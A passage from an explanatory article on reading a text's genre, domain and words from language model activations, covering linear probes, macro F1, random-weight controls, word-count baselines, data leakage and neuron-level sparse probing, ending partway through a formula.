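# Reading a text's genre, domain and exact words from a language model's activations

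## What does it mean to read a text's type from a model's activations?

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It produces whole sentences by repeating this step. To make each prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. Since about 2015, some researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute, have asked what an observer could work out about a text from these numbers alone, such as whether it was a story or a contract, which programming language it used, or even which words it contained. They are interested partly in monitoring what models do and partly in privacy. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a company that stores activations is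 in effect storing its users' words.

### From an error message to vectors

When a Python program uses a variable that does not exist, Python stops and prints something like this (with an extra line quoting the faulty code, if it can find the file):

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "shop.py", line 12, in total
NameError: name 'price' is not defined
```

Before the model processes the message, a tokenizer cuts it into words, word fragments, punctuation marks and spaces from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B has one of about 128,000, so "Traceback" may be one token in one model and two in another. Suppose the whole message is 35 tokens long.

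Nearly all large language models are transformers, the design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call standard. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and then passes the 35 vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the vectors that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

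$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling operation. Nothing overwrites the old vector. The running sum at each token position, made up of the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, is the residual stream.

The MLP works on each position separately, while attention carries information between positions. Attention compares a vector computed at the current position with vectors computed at the positions up to it, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a mix of those positions' contents in proportion to the weights. This is how the vector at "defined", the last word of the error message, can carry information about "NameError". In left-to-right models, the vector at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position (*Recovering Input Text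 from Hidden States*, 2026), so the vector at "Traceback" is the same whether the program failed on a missing variable or a missing file.

A model with seven billion parameters typically has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. At that size, the message's 35 tokens produce 35 × 32 = 1,120 vectors, or about 4.6 million numbers. An activation, also called a hidden state, is usually one of these vectors, taken from one token at one layer. Some experiments instead record the output of a single attention module or MLP, or the individual units inside an MLP, called neurons.

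### Domain, genre and topic

Researchers in language processing have never agreed on what a "domain" is. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls the term overloaded. It usually refers to texts that share a topic or genre, but it can also cover medium, style and the writer's demographics. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) separates a text's source, topic and genre, and treats genre as independent of topic. Topic is the subject matter, which often shows in the choice of words. The sense of domain that fits most experiments on activations is a text's subject area or source, such as law or software. Genre is a text's form and purpose, such as narrative, instruction or news report.

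These properties can vary independently, even within one text. A court opinion belongs to the domain of law, but its opening pages may be a plain narrative of who entered the shop, when, and what the clerk saw. The error message belongs to the domain of software and its purpose is to report a fault, but its second line is close to code and its third ends in an English sentence.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how far subject and form go together on the web. They gave every page in a large collection one of 24 topics and, separately, one of 24 formats. Law appears on both lists, as the topic "Crime & Law" and as the format "Legal Notices", while the transcript of a court hearing falls under the format for audio transcripts. The overlap between the topic labels $T$ and the format labels $F$ is their normalised mutual information,

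$$\mathrm{NMI}(T;F) = \frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)},$$

where $I$ is the information that one label gives about the other and $H$ is the uncertainty of each label by itself. A value of 0 means that knowing the topic does not help to guess the format. Wettig and colleagues found about 0.10, with exceptions such as software development, which often comes as documentation. They also let an algorithm group the pages by similarity, using vectors from a separate text-embedding model, and the groups followed topic (0.46) much more closely than format (0.13). A classifier that appears to recognise a genre may therefore be picking up the subject matter that happens to accompany it in the dataset.

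Label lists sometimes mix genre with topic. One dataset in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) has the genres "news report", "opinion" and "sports report", the last of which is partly a topic. Another of the paper's datasets sorts passages into instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative and code, and the error message doesn't clearly fit any of these.

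People find genre hard to name too, at least from short extracts. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had twelve annotators assign texts to eleven genres, with three annotators per text, and compared the majority vote with the text's actual source. The vote was right 68% of the time for single sentences and 81% for five-sentence passages. All the annotators who saw the sentence "Is that all that's left?" took it for conversation, but it came from fiction. A classifier working from activations is unlikely to do better on that sentence, except by exploiting quirks of the collection, because the sentence doesn't contain enough information to identify its genre.

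### Probes

The usual instrument for naming a text's type is a probe: a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from activations, leaving the model unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes for image networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists what the method needs: a model, a dataset of labelled inputs, a classifier and a measure of its performance. In the simplest version the classifier is

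$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $W$ is a table of weights with one row per label, and $b$ holds one constant per label. Multiplying $h$ by a row of $W$ and adding the constant gives a score for that label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the labels are code, narrative and instructions, and the error message scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the probe predicts "code".

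To train the probe, researchers run the model on labelled texts, save the activation for each one, and adjust $W$ and $b$ to lower the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. In the example, the loss is about 0.4 if the correct label is "code" and about 2.4 if it is "instructions". Alain and Bengio note that training a probe of this form can't get stuck in a false minimum. Overfitting is a greater danger, because a probe with thousands of inputs can memorise a small dataset, so the probe should be judged on texts kept out of training. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained on 80% of their passages and tested on the other 20%. They also ran the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, called a random-weight control, to show how much of the score doesn't depend on what the model learned.

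A good score on new texts shows that the property can be decoded from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore class probing as correlational evidence.

A probe takes one vector, and the error message supplies 35 per layer. Combining them into one is called pooling, and the common choice is the average:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t.$$

Because the scores are linear in $h$, the score of the average equals the average of the scores, so each token's score has a weight of one thirty-fifth. A signal present at every position, such as the text being about Python, keeps its full size, while a signal at a single position, such as the name `price`, shrinks to a thirty-fifth of its size. Averaging also hides which tokens a signal came from. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of French text, where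 a unit active on French nouns looks much like one active on French verbs after averaging. Taking the maximum over the tokens, the other option the paper mentions, has the same drawback.

The alternative is to use the last token alone. Its vector is the only one that can contain information from the entire passage, but the model also computes the next token from it, so much of its content may concern what comes next. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the vectors over each passage. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) did the same, and in one test it also required the probe to beat a classifier based only on word frequencies by ten percentage points. Such a baseline is useful for work on domain because a text's vocabulary strongly reflects its topic.

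### Scoring a probe with macro F1

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, overstates how well a probe performs when some labels are rare. One of the datasets that Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues used has 6,992 news reports and only 214 instructional texts, so a probe could get every instructional text wrong and lose little accuracy. They reported macro F1 instead of accuracy.

For a single label, precision is the share of the probe's uses of the label that are correct, and recall is the share of the texts with that label that the probe finds. F1 combines the two:

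$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels. Take an invented test set of 100 passages, on which a probe gives these answers:

| True label | Probe: narrative | Probe: code | Probe: error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative (70) | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Code (20) | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Error message (10) | 0 | 8 | 2 |

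Ninety answers are correct, so accuracy is 0.90. Narrative has an F1 of 1. For code, precision is 18/26 and recall is 18/20, so F1 is 0.78. For error messages, precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/10, so F1 is 0.29. Macro F1 is the average of these three scores, 0.69. It is lower than the accuracy because the probe mistakes most error messages for code.

### Three kinds of reader and what they have to work with

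In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) uses the word "reader" for any method that turns an activation into text. If we extend the word slightly to include classifiers, it covers three quite different kinds of method.

- A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels. Given the error message it can answer "code", but if nobody put "error message" on the list, it can never give that answer.
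- An inversion algorithm returns tokens. Success means the message itself, down to `shop.py` and line 12, and anyone with the model can check the result by running the recovered text through it and comparing activations.
- A language model trained for the purpose writes a description, perhaps "a Python traceback ending in an undefined variable". An activation oracle, the kind that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained, answers questions about an activation. A natural language autoencoder adds a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description. The output is open-ended, and it can be wrong in open-ended ways: Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found descriptions that had the theme of a text right and its particulars wrong.

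Results also depend on what the observer has. The minimum is a single activation vector, which is nearly useless with nothing to compare it to. Barez and colleagues explain that the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no privileged meaning, so someone must first have matched activations from the same model with known texts. Once a probe or a model that describes activations exists, it can give an answer from a single vector.

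An observer with the vectors at all positions has much more information about the text than an observer with only one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares a describing model that received one vector with another that received vectors from 12 consecutive positions. On average, the descriptions from one vector shared a run of 2.8 tokens with the source text, compared with 11.2 tokens for the descriptions from twelve.

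An observer is in the strongest position when they have both the model's weights and the vectors at all positions, because they can then test guesses by running the model. The exact inversion method of Nikolaou and colleagues needs both. They also prove that, under ordinary conditions, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token, so the last token's vector is enough in principle to identify the whole prompt. They don't give an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector alone, and leave this to future work.

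An activation can thus contain information that a given reader cannot extract. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw hexadecimal code, which contains all the image data but which a person could not quickly recognize as a lion. They found the same effect in the image classifier ResNet-50. The error of their linear probes fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, even though no later layer can hold more information about an image than an earlier one. The error fell because the later layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

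Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This is true if, as in their theorem, any difference between two vectors counts as information, however small. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of last-token vectors they found were 0.001 apart. An algorithm that can rerun the model may be able to use a difference that small, while a probe trained on a few thousand examples may not. Different methods can also give different results on the same activation. Denamganaï tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe detected this from the activations of both models tested, but the written descriptions of the activations never mentioned the hint.

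## How accurately do probes name the genre or domain of a text?

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained probes to identify the genre of a passage from the activations of Mistral-7B. Their best probes reached a macro F1 of 0.98 on passages that a Mistral model had written and 0.71 on texts from the web. Both scores are far above those from always predicting the most common class, which are about 0.11 on the first dataset and 0.06 on the second. It is less clear how much of either score reflects something the model has learned about genre, because vocabulary, the way the data were split and quirks of the texts' origin can also raise a probe's score.

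### The genre experiment

For the first dataset, the team wrote 68 open-ended prompts and had Mistral-7B-Instruct, the version that follows instructions, produce more like them, for a total of 669. The prompts include requests for a tale about a machine that predicts the future and for a C++ class that represents a geometric shape. The same model answered each prompt in at most 500 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo then split the answers into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labelled each one. People reviewed the labels and removed the mislabelled chunks.

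The second dataset comes from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), in which "register" means roughly genre. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) says CORE has nearly 50,000 texts from the open web. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) says it has eight main registers and about 30 finer ones, and that a text mixing several registers can have several labels. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues merged the finer registers into eight classes of their own and gave each text one label.

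| Synthetic chunks | Number | CORE texts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional | 1,159 | News report | 6,992 |
| Explanatory | 699 | Informational | 5,917 |
| Speech | 548 | Opinion | 4,594 |
| Narrative | 542 | Sports report | 1,975 |
| Code | 290 | Personal blog | 1,849 |
| | | Persuasion | 950 |
| | | Discussion | 832 |
| | | Instructional | 214 |
| **Sum** | **3,238** | **Sum** | **23,323** |

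The team reports that the synthetic dataset has 3,914 chunks, but its five classes add up to only 3,238. GPT-4 could also label a chunk "other", which may explain the missing 676.

The team ran every text through Mistral-7B and recorded the residual stream and the output of each attention module and each MLP. They averaged these vectors over the tokens and rescaled every coordinate to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Then they used Lazy Predict, a tool that tries many standard classifiers, with nearly all settings at their defaults.

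On both datasets, the probes scored higher on activations from later layers. The evidence is mixed on whether this reflects a shift from representing words to representing meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to identify the input token at each position from that position's hidden state. Their success fell over the earlier layers, partly recovered in later ones, and fell again near the end. A genre or domain probe on a late layer may therefore still rely on which words the text contains.

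Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that CORE is harder because it has more classes and they are more alike. When they plotted the texts using vectors from a separate embedding model, the synthetic genres formed fairly distinct clusters, while the CORE genres overlapped heavily. Even human annotators who applied CORE's scheme to similar French and Swedish web corpora agreed with each other at F1 scores of only 78% and 84% before discussing their differences. These figures aren't directly comparable with the probe's 0.71, but they suggest that a perfect score on CORE would be neither possible nor meaningful.

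The CORE score is also less certain than one would expect from 23,323 texts, because some classes are rare. The test set is a fifth of the data and contains only about 43 instructional texts, yet that class counts for one eighth of the macro F1. A probe that missed all of them could not score above 0.875, even if it classified every other text correctly.

The published scores are also the highest among combinations of several classifiers, many layers and two kinds of activations, and the team describes no separate set of texts for choosing among them. Picking the highest score on the test set favours combinations that did well on it by chance. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, avoided this by choosing the layer from the training data alone and using each test set once. The bias in the genre scores is probably small, because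 the test sets contain about 650 synthetic chunks and several thousand CORE texts.

### Chunks of the same text in training and test data

A more serious possible problem is leakage, where the test set contains material too closely related to the training set. The synthetic dataset has about five labelled chunks per prompt, and Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues don't state whether they kept chunks from the same text in the same set. If they assigned chunks at random, a test chunk from a five-chunk text had a 99.8% chance ($1 - 0.2^4$) of having at least one other chunk from that text in the training set.

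This matters for one of their published examples, a story about an inventor named Archimedes in the city of Zephyra. GPT-4 labelled four of its chunks narrative and one explanatory. A probe trained on some of the narrative chunks could associate "Archimedes" or "Oracular Apparatus" with the narrative label, and so classify the other narrative chunks correctly without learning any general features of narrative. It would probably misclassify the explanatory chunk.

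The usual remedy is to divide the data by source text. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which classifies the steps of a model's written reasoning, puts all the steps for one question in the same set. This problem is less likely to affect the CORE score, because the team labelled whole web texts instead of cutting them up.

The synthetic passages may also have made the task easier. A Mistral model wrote them from prompts the team designed to elicit particular genres, so they are likely to be typical examples. The story begins with "Once upon a time", and the C++ code begins with a comment identifying it as a C++ program. Such passages are the right test material for monitoring what a Mistral model writes, but a poor guide to how well a probe would do on a court opinion that opens with a story.

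### Random-weight controls

In their random-weight control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues found that probes on the real Mistral-7B did better on both datasets than probes on a copy with random parameters. They concluded that the probes rely on real representations, not spurious correlations. In an informal account of the project, however, they called the gap between the two models "surprisingly small" and suspected that the probes drew more on spurious correlations than on meaning. In the same account, they also called the random model's scores "much worse" than the real model's. The paper shows these scores only as curves on a chart, so the size of the gap is hard to determine.

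An untrained model can do well on this task because it still gives each token in the vocabulary its own vector. Let $e_w$ be the random starting vector of token $w$, and let $c_w$ be the number of times that the token occurs in a text of $T$ tokens. The average of the starting vectors, and the score that a linear probe computes from it for label $k$, are

$$\bar e = \sum_w \frac{c_w}{T}\, e_w, \qquad W_k \cdot \bar e + b_k = \sum_w \frac{c_w}{T}\,(W_k \cdot e_w) + b_k.$$

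The right-hand side is a word-count classifier. Each token adds its frequency times the weight $W_k \cdot e_w$ to the score. The probe has 4,096 adjustable numbers per label and Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the probe can't set every weight independently. It can still give large weights to the curly brackets and semicolons that mark C++ code, and could do the same for "Traceback" if error messages were a class. The random layers above add scrambled mixtures, but the residual stream keeps the starting vectors as part of its sum.

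Measurements on untrained models are consistent with this. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in trained and untrained copies of three models. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Mistral 7B scored 0.844 when trained and 0.679 when untrained. The untrained copy kept about half of the trained model's lead over chance, though almost none of its features made sense to a reader. The paper attributes this remaining lead to similarities between token vectors that survive random layers, and finds the effect stronger in Mistral because its vocabulary is small. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reached a similar conclusion for grammatical labels. Its untrained models did better than always guessing the most frequent label but far worse than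 the trained ones, and they relied mostly on word identity.

If a probe does clearly better on the trained model than on the random one, training has made the genre easier to decode. The difference can't come from uneven class sizes, text length or the probe's ability to memorise, unless these help more with the trained model. *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* (2023) reports such a difference for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time. Its hidden state predicted the main topic of a passage 15% to 30% better than an untrained copy's did.

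But the control can't show which part of the training was responsible. Training changes the token vectors as well as the layers above them, and in a trained model words of related meaning have similar vectors. A probe that has learned from "court" and "judge" can therefore classify a text that contains "tribunal", even if the layers contribute nothing. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested trained word vectors without trained layers by feeding them into networks with random weights. They compared these networks with two trained sentence encoders on ten tasks, including classifying reviews and questions. On average, the best random network scored 1.7 points below one encoder, InferSent, and 0.4 above the other, SkipThought. A more informative control for genre would keep Mistral's trained token vectors and randomise only the layers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic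 Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used this design on an earlier language model, ELMo.

The control also doesn't rule out leakage or shortcuts in the data. If a trained model represents the name "Archimedes" more distinctly than a random one does, a leaky split will help the trained model more and widen the gap between the two.

The choice of measure can also hide differences between trained and random models. Voita and Titov note that probes on random models reach surprisingly high accuracy, and propose measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule. Trained and random models differed widely on this measure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels, and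 found that features from random and trained models often got similar scores on standard interpretability measures.

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues took the idea of a control from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Hewitt and Liang kept the model but randomised the labels, giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

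This test works because the same words appear in the training and test data. Whole texts seldom repeat, so a probe usually can't predict random labels for them. When *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shuffled the training labels of descriptions of ten emotions, the probe's accuracy dropped to 10.6%, against 10% for guessing. Random labels could still test for leakage in Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues' synthetic data. When all chunks of a text share a random label, a probe will beat chance only if chunks of that text are in both the training and test sets.

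### Word-count baselines

A word-count baseline measures the contribution of vocabulary directly. The common version weights each count by how unusual the word is. If $\mathrm{tf}(w,d)$ is the frequency of word $w$ in text $d$, $N$ is the number of texts and $\mathrm{df}(w)$ is the number that contain the word, then in its basic form

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d) = \mathrm{tf}(w,d)\,\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(w)}.$$

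In a collection of 1,000 texts, a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of zero, and one that occurs in ten has a weight of 4.6. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets the rule that a probe is evidence about the inside of a model only to the extent that it beats the strongest classifier without access to the hidden state.

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues report no word-count baseline, so their paper doesn't show how accurate word counts alone would be on either dataset. Several papers make this comparison for related labels. The closest is *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), which classifies requests to a language model into eight types. The types combine three yes-or-no properties: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, such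 as by booking a flight. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares word counts with a detector that uses activations, and *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) does so for the grade of evidence behind medical claims.

| Labels | Source | Word-based classifier | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight request types | Choo and colleagues | 86.0% | 94.0% |
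| Same types, misleading wording | Choo and colleagues | 38.6% | 60.5% |
| Ten emotions | *From Encoding to Generation* | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Positive or negative sentiment (AUC) | *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Grade of clinical evidence | *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* | 78.9 | lower in all 22 models |

The results from Choo and colleagues are for Llama 3.1 8B, shown next to the better of two word-based classifiers. On the ordinary requests, the classifier that counts single words and pairs of words scored 83.3%, and the one that also uses short runs of characters scored 86.0%.

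Activations helped most where the order and combination of words matter. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives "not bad" as an example of a phrase that a word-count classifier misjudges. Word counts alone reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic messages and attempts to bypass a model's safety training, which tend to contain giveaway words. For clinical evidence, the words contained all the useful information in the activations, and adding the activations to the word counts lowered the score by 5.6 points. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* found both patterns in one experiment. Its probes beat the word-based classifiers overall in three models, but not on steps that split a problem into parts, where the same stock phrases tend to recur.

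Code can probably be identified mostly by its vocabulary, because its symbols are so distinctive. Researchers have found single neurons that are active on most tokens of one programming language. Narrative and explanation share more of their words and differ in tense, sequence and purpose, so activations should add more to what word counts reveal. F1 scores for each class, reported alongside a word-count baseline, would show whether this is true for Mistral.

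### How much of a score is left after a control

*From Encoding to Generation* gives enough baselines for a worked example. Its probe on layer 11 named the right one of ten emotions in 63.6% of cases. Guessing gets 10%, so the probe is 53.6 points above chance. The word-count classifier scored 54.6%, and a probe on the model's initial token vectors scored 54.5%. Subtracting the stronger of the two leaves

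$$63.6 - 54.6 = 9.0 \text{ points}.$$

Only about a sixth of the lead over chance ($9.0/53.6$) is therefore beyond the reach of a word-count classifier.

Nine points can mean different things at different heights of the scale, so it helps to ask what share of the baseline's errors the probe removes. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses this formula with random labels as the control, and it works for any baseline:

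$$\text{share of errors removed} = 1 - \frac{\text{probe's error}}{\text{baseline's error}}.$$

The probe makes 20% fewer errors than the baseline for emotions (an error rate of 36.4%, compared with 45.4%) and 57% fewer for request types (6.0%, compared with 14.0%). The gap in percentage points is slightly smaller for request types, at 8.0 compared with 9.0.

Another weakness of subtraction is that it assumes the probe gets right whatever the baseline gets right, and for the same reason. Di Cicco's experiment shows how misleading this can be. He trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B, a small open model, would solve a programming task, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. The probe's AUC was 0.881. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, presumably because long tasks tend to be harder. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.224 of the probe's 0.381 lead over chance, or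 59%.

Di Cicco instead removed the effect of length from the activations. For each coordinate, he fitted a straight line predicting its value from the number of tokens in the prompt, subtracted the prediction, and trained the probe on what was left. The probe's AUC was 0.842, so 90% of the lead remained. Most of what the probe used was therefore separate from length, although length alone would have been a fair predictor. The procedure removes only linear effects, so a probe could still use a nonlinear one. This control would suit genre probes well, since recipes, tweets and court opinions differ greatly in length, but Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues don't report a control for length.

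### New topics and new sources

A probe that has learned to recognise genres should also work on texts from a website or subject area absent from its training data. Many genre collections make this hard to test. In the corpus of *BERT Goes Off-Topic* (2023), the instructions come from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, the reviews from Amazon and the encyclopedic articles from Wikipedia. Each source also covers some topics more than others. A classifier could therefore appear to recognise genres when it has only learned to tell the websites apart.

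*BERT Goes Off-Topic* separates genre from topic by estimating the topic of every text and then testing genre classifiers on topics absent from their training data. Its sequel, *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024), gives the example of an album review that mentions Miles Davis and John Coltrane. The text's genre is "review" and its topic is "entertainment", while other reviews in the corpus cover science or history. Both papers test text classifiers, but the same design would work for probes on activations. CORE draws its texts from across the open web, so it avoids the crudest confound, in which each genre comes from its own website.

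Choo and colleagues built such a test into their study of request types. They wrote scenarios in 25 subject areas and included one request of each type in every scenario, so that the probes could not infer the type from the subject. They kept each scenario's eight requests together when splitting the data, and reserved five subject areas for testing. They also added 200 test requests, most of them from benchmarks they had not used for the main training data. On all 920 test requests, the probes for four models scored between 92.5% and 94.8%. When asked to classify the same requests in words after seeing four examples, Llama 3.1 8B itself got 68.0% right.

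Misleading wording lowered accuracy much more than new subjects did. For example, one request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", says that it lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is in the request. On 220 requests of this kind, the accuracy of the probe for Llama fell to 60.5%. The word-based classifiers fell further, to below 39%, so the activations contained some information beyond the words themselves, but the probe evidently still relied considerably on the words.

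*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found an even sharper drop. It trained a probe to tell whether a moral question was about rules or about consequences, holding out each of four datasets in turn for testing. The probe scored at least 0.90 on three of the datasets and failed on the fourth, where the two kinds of question open with nearly the same words. The paper then reported tests on questions rewritten to remove the phrasing of the training templates. Two word-count classifiers that had scored 1.000 on the original material fell to 0.500 and 0.438, no better than chance. The probe scored 0.594, while simple keyword matching scored 0.750. The probe thus depended on phrasing, despite its high scores on three datasets it had not been trained on.

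### Domain signals and the choice of a model

The most extensive study of domain in activations is *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded a model's activations as it processed a question, before it began to answer. They used four left-to-right models with two to seven billion parameters (Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B). Their main source was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They took 30 of its subjects and sorted them into mathematics, biomedicine, law and humanities.

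At each layer, they computed the standard deviation of the coordinates of the last token's vector, a measure of how widely the numbers spread. Each question thus becomes a curve with one value per layer, or 32 values for Phi-3-mini. This discards the vector's direction, the only information a linear probe uses, but the curves of questions from the same domain still lay close together. Mathematics and biomedicine overlapped, especially in Gemma-2B, and law stood out in Phi-3-mini and Llama2-7B. DeBERTa, which processes text in both directions, produced curves with no clear pattern.

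The team then varied the source and style of the prompts within three domains, using twelve datasets in all. The mathematics prompts, for example, included multiple-choice questions, short word problems and problems with a required answer format. In Phi-3-mini, the curves differed between prompt styles in the early layers, most of all for law, and settled from layer 16 onward. The curves also kept much of their shape in versions of the models that other developers had fine-tuned on medical, legal or financial text.

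This is decent evidence that the curves do not depend on one prompt template. It is weaker evidence that they reflect domain, because the comparison does not control for prompt length, and the law questions include long excerpts from court opinions. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues warn that the curves may not carry over to other datasets with the same domain label.

One study measured how useful a model's activations were for routing, which means choosing the model that should answer a question. It did not report how often its classifier named the right domain. The classifier, a small neural network, learned to predict the domain from Phi-3-mini's hidden states on 4,000 MMLU questions. Questions it classified as mathematics went to a version of Phi-3-mini fine-tuned on mathematics, biomedical questions went to a medical version, and the rest went to the original model. Average accuracy over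 six datasets was 0.395, compared with 0.352 when every dataset went to the model assigned to its domain, a relative gain of 12.3%.

The gain suggests that the network identified domains poorly. About 95% of it comes from two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 0.400 to 0.560, and MATH, where it rose from 0.057 to 0.144. A network that recognised every problem as mathematics would have sent them all to the mathematics model and scored exactly 0.400 and 0.057. This network must have sent many of the problems to other models, which solved them more often than the mathematics model did. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models had overfitted to their training data. A DeBERTa classifier that used the text of the questions scored 0.395 on GSM8K and 0.060 on MATH, close to what correct labels would produce. It may well have routed questions less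 effectively because it identified their domains more accurately.

Later routers do without the domain label. *LLM Router* (2026) uses activations from processing the prompt to predict whether a given model will answer correctly. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested this kind of approach on unfamiliar material by leaving out one benchmark at a time. Their simplest method finds the 100 training questions most similar to a new one and picks the model that did best on them, with a deduction for cost. They measured similarity either with a text-embedding model, which gives texts of similar meaning nearby vectors, or with the last token's activation at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

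With the embedding model, this method scored 0.6615 on unfamiliar benchmarks in one collection, no better than always using the best single model (0.6618). The score is accuracy minus a penalty for cost. Using activations instead raised it to 0.7007. Activations also improved nearly all the other routing methods that Torti and colleagues tried, on two collections of benchmarks. The embedding model tended to match questions by topic or prompt format, even when the models' performance on the matching questions was a poor guide to their performance on the new one. The activations much more often matched questions that called for the same form of answer, such as a multiple-choice letter, though Torti and colleagues found that this explains only part of the improvement.

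## Which neurons and features mark code, legal text and error messages?

A genre probe on Mistral-7B can combine all 4,096 coordinates of an activation, so its score doesn't show which parts of the model respond to a kind of text. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that are active on most tokens of French, Go code or US patent documents, and on few other tokens. Later work found a direction in activation space that responds to bugs in code. There is much less evidence about legal text, and hardly any about error messages.

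### Sparse probing

The MLP in each layer contains thousands of neurons. Neuron $j$ multiplies the incoming vector $h$ by its own weights $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ that turns strongly negative values into values near zero. The result, $a_j$, is the neuron's activation. The MLP then adds the neuron's fixed output vector $v_j$ to the residual stream, scaled by $a_j$:

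$$a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot h + b_j), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_j a_j v_j + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant vector. Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, a neuron is more likely to have a meaning of its own than a coordinate of the residual stream is.

A $k$-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, the probe applies a threshold to one neuron's activation, for example classifying text as Go code if the activation is high enough.

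The hard part is choosing the neurons. Pythia-70M, the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues tested, has 2,048 neurons per layer, and there are 1.4 billion ways to pick three of them. One shortcut is to score each neuron by how much its average activation differs between texts in the class and all other texts,

$$s_j = \bar a_j^{\,\text{in}} - \bar a_j^{\,\text{out}},$$

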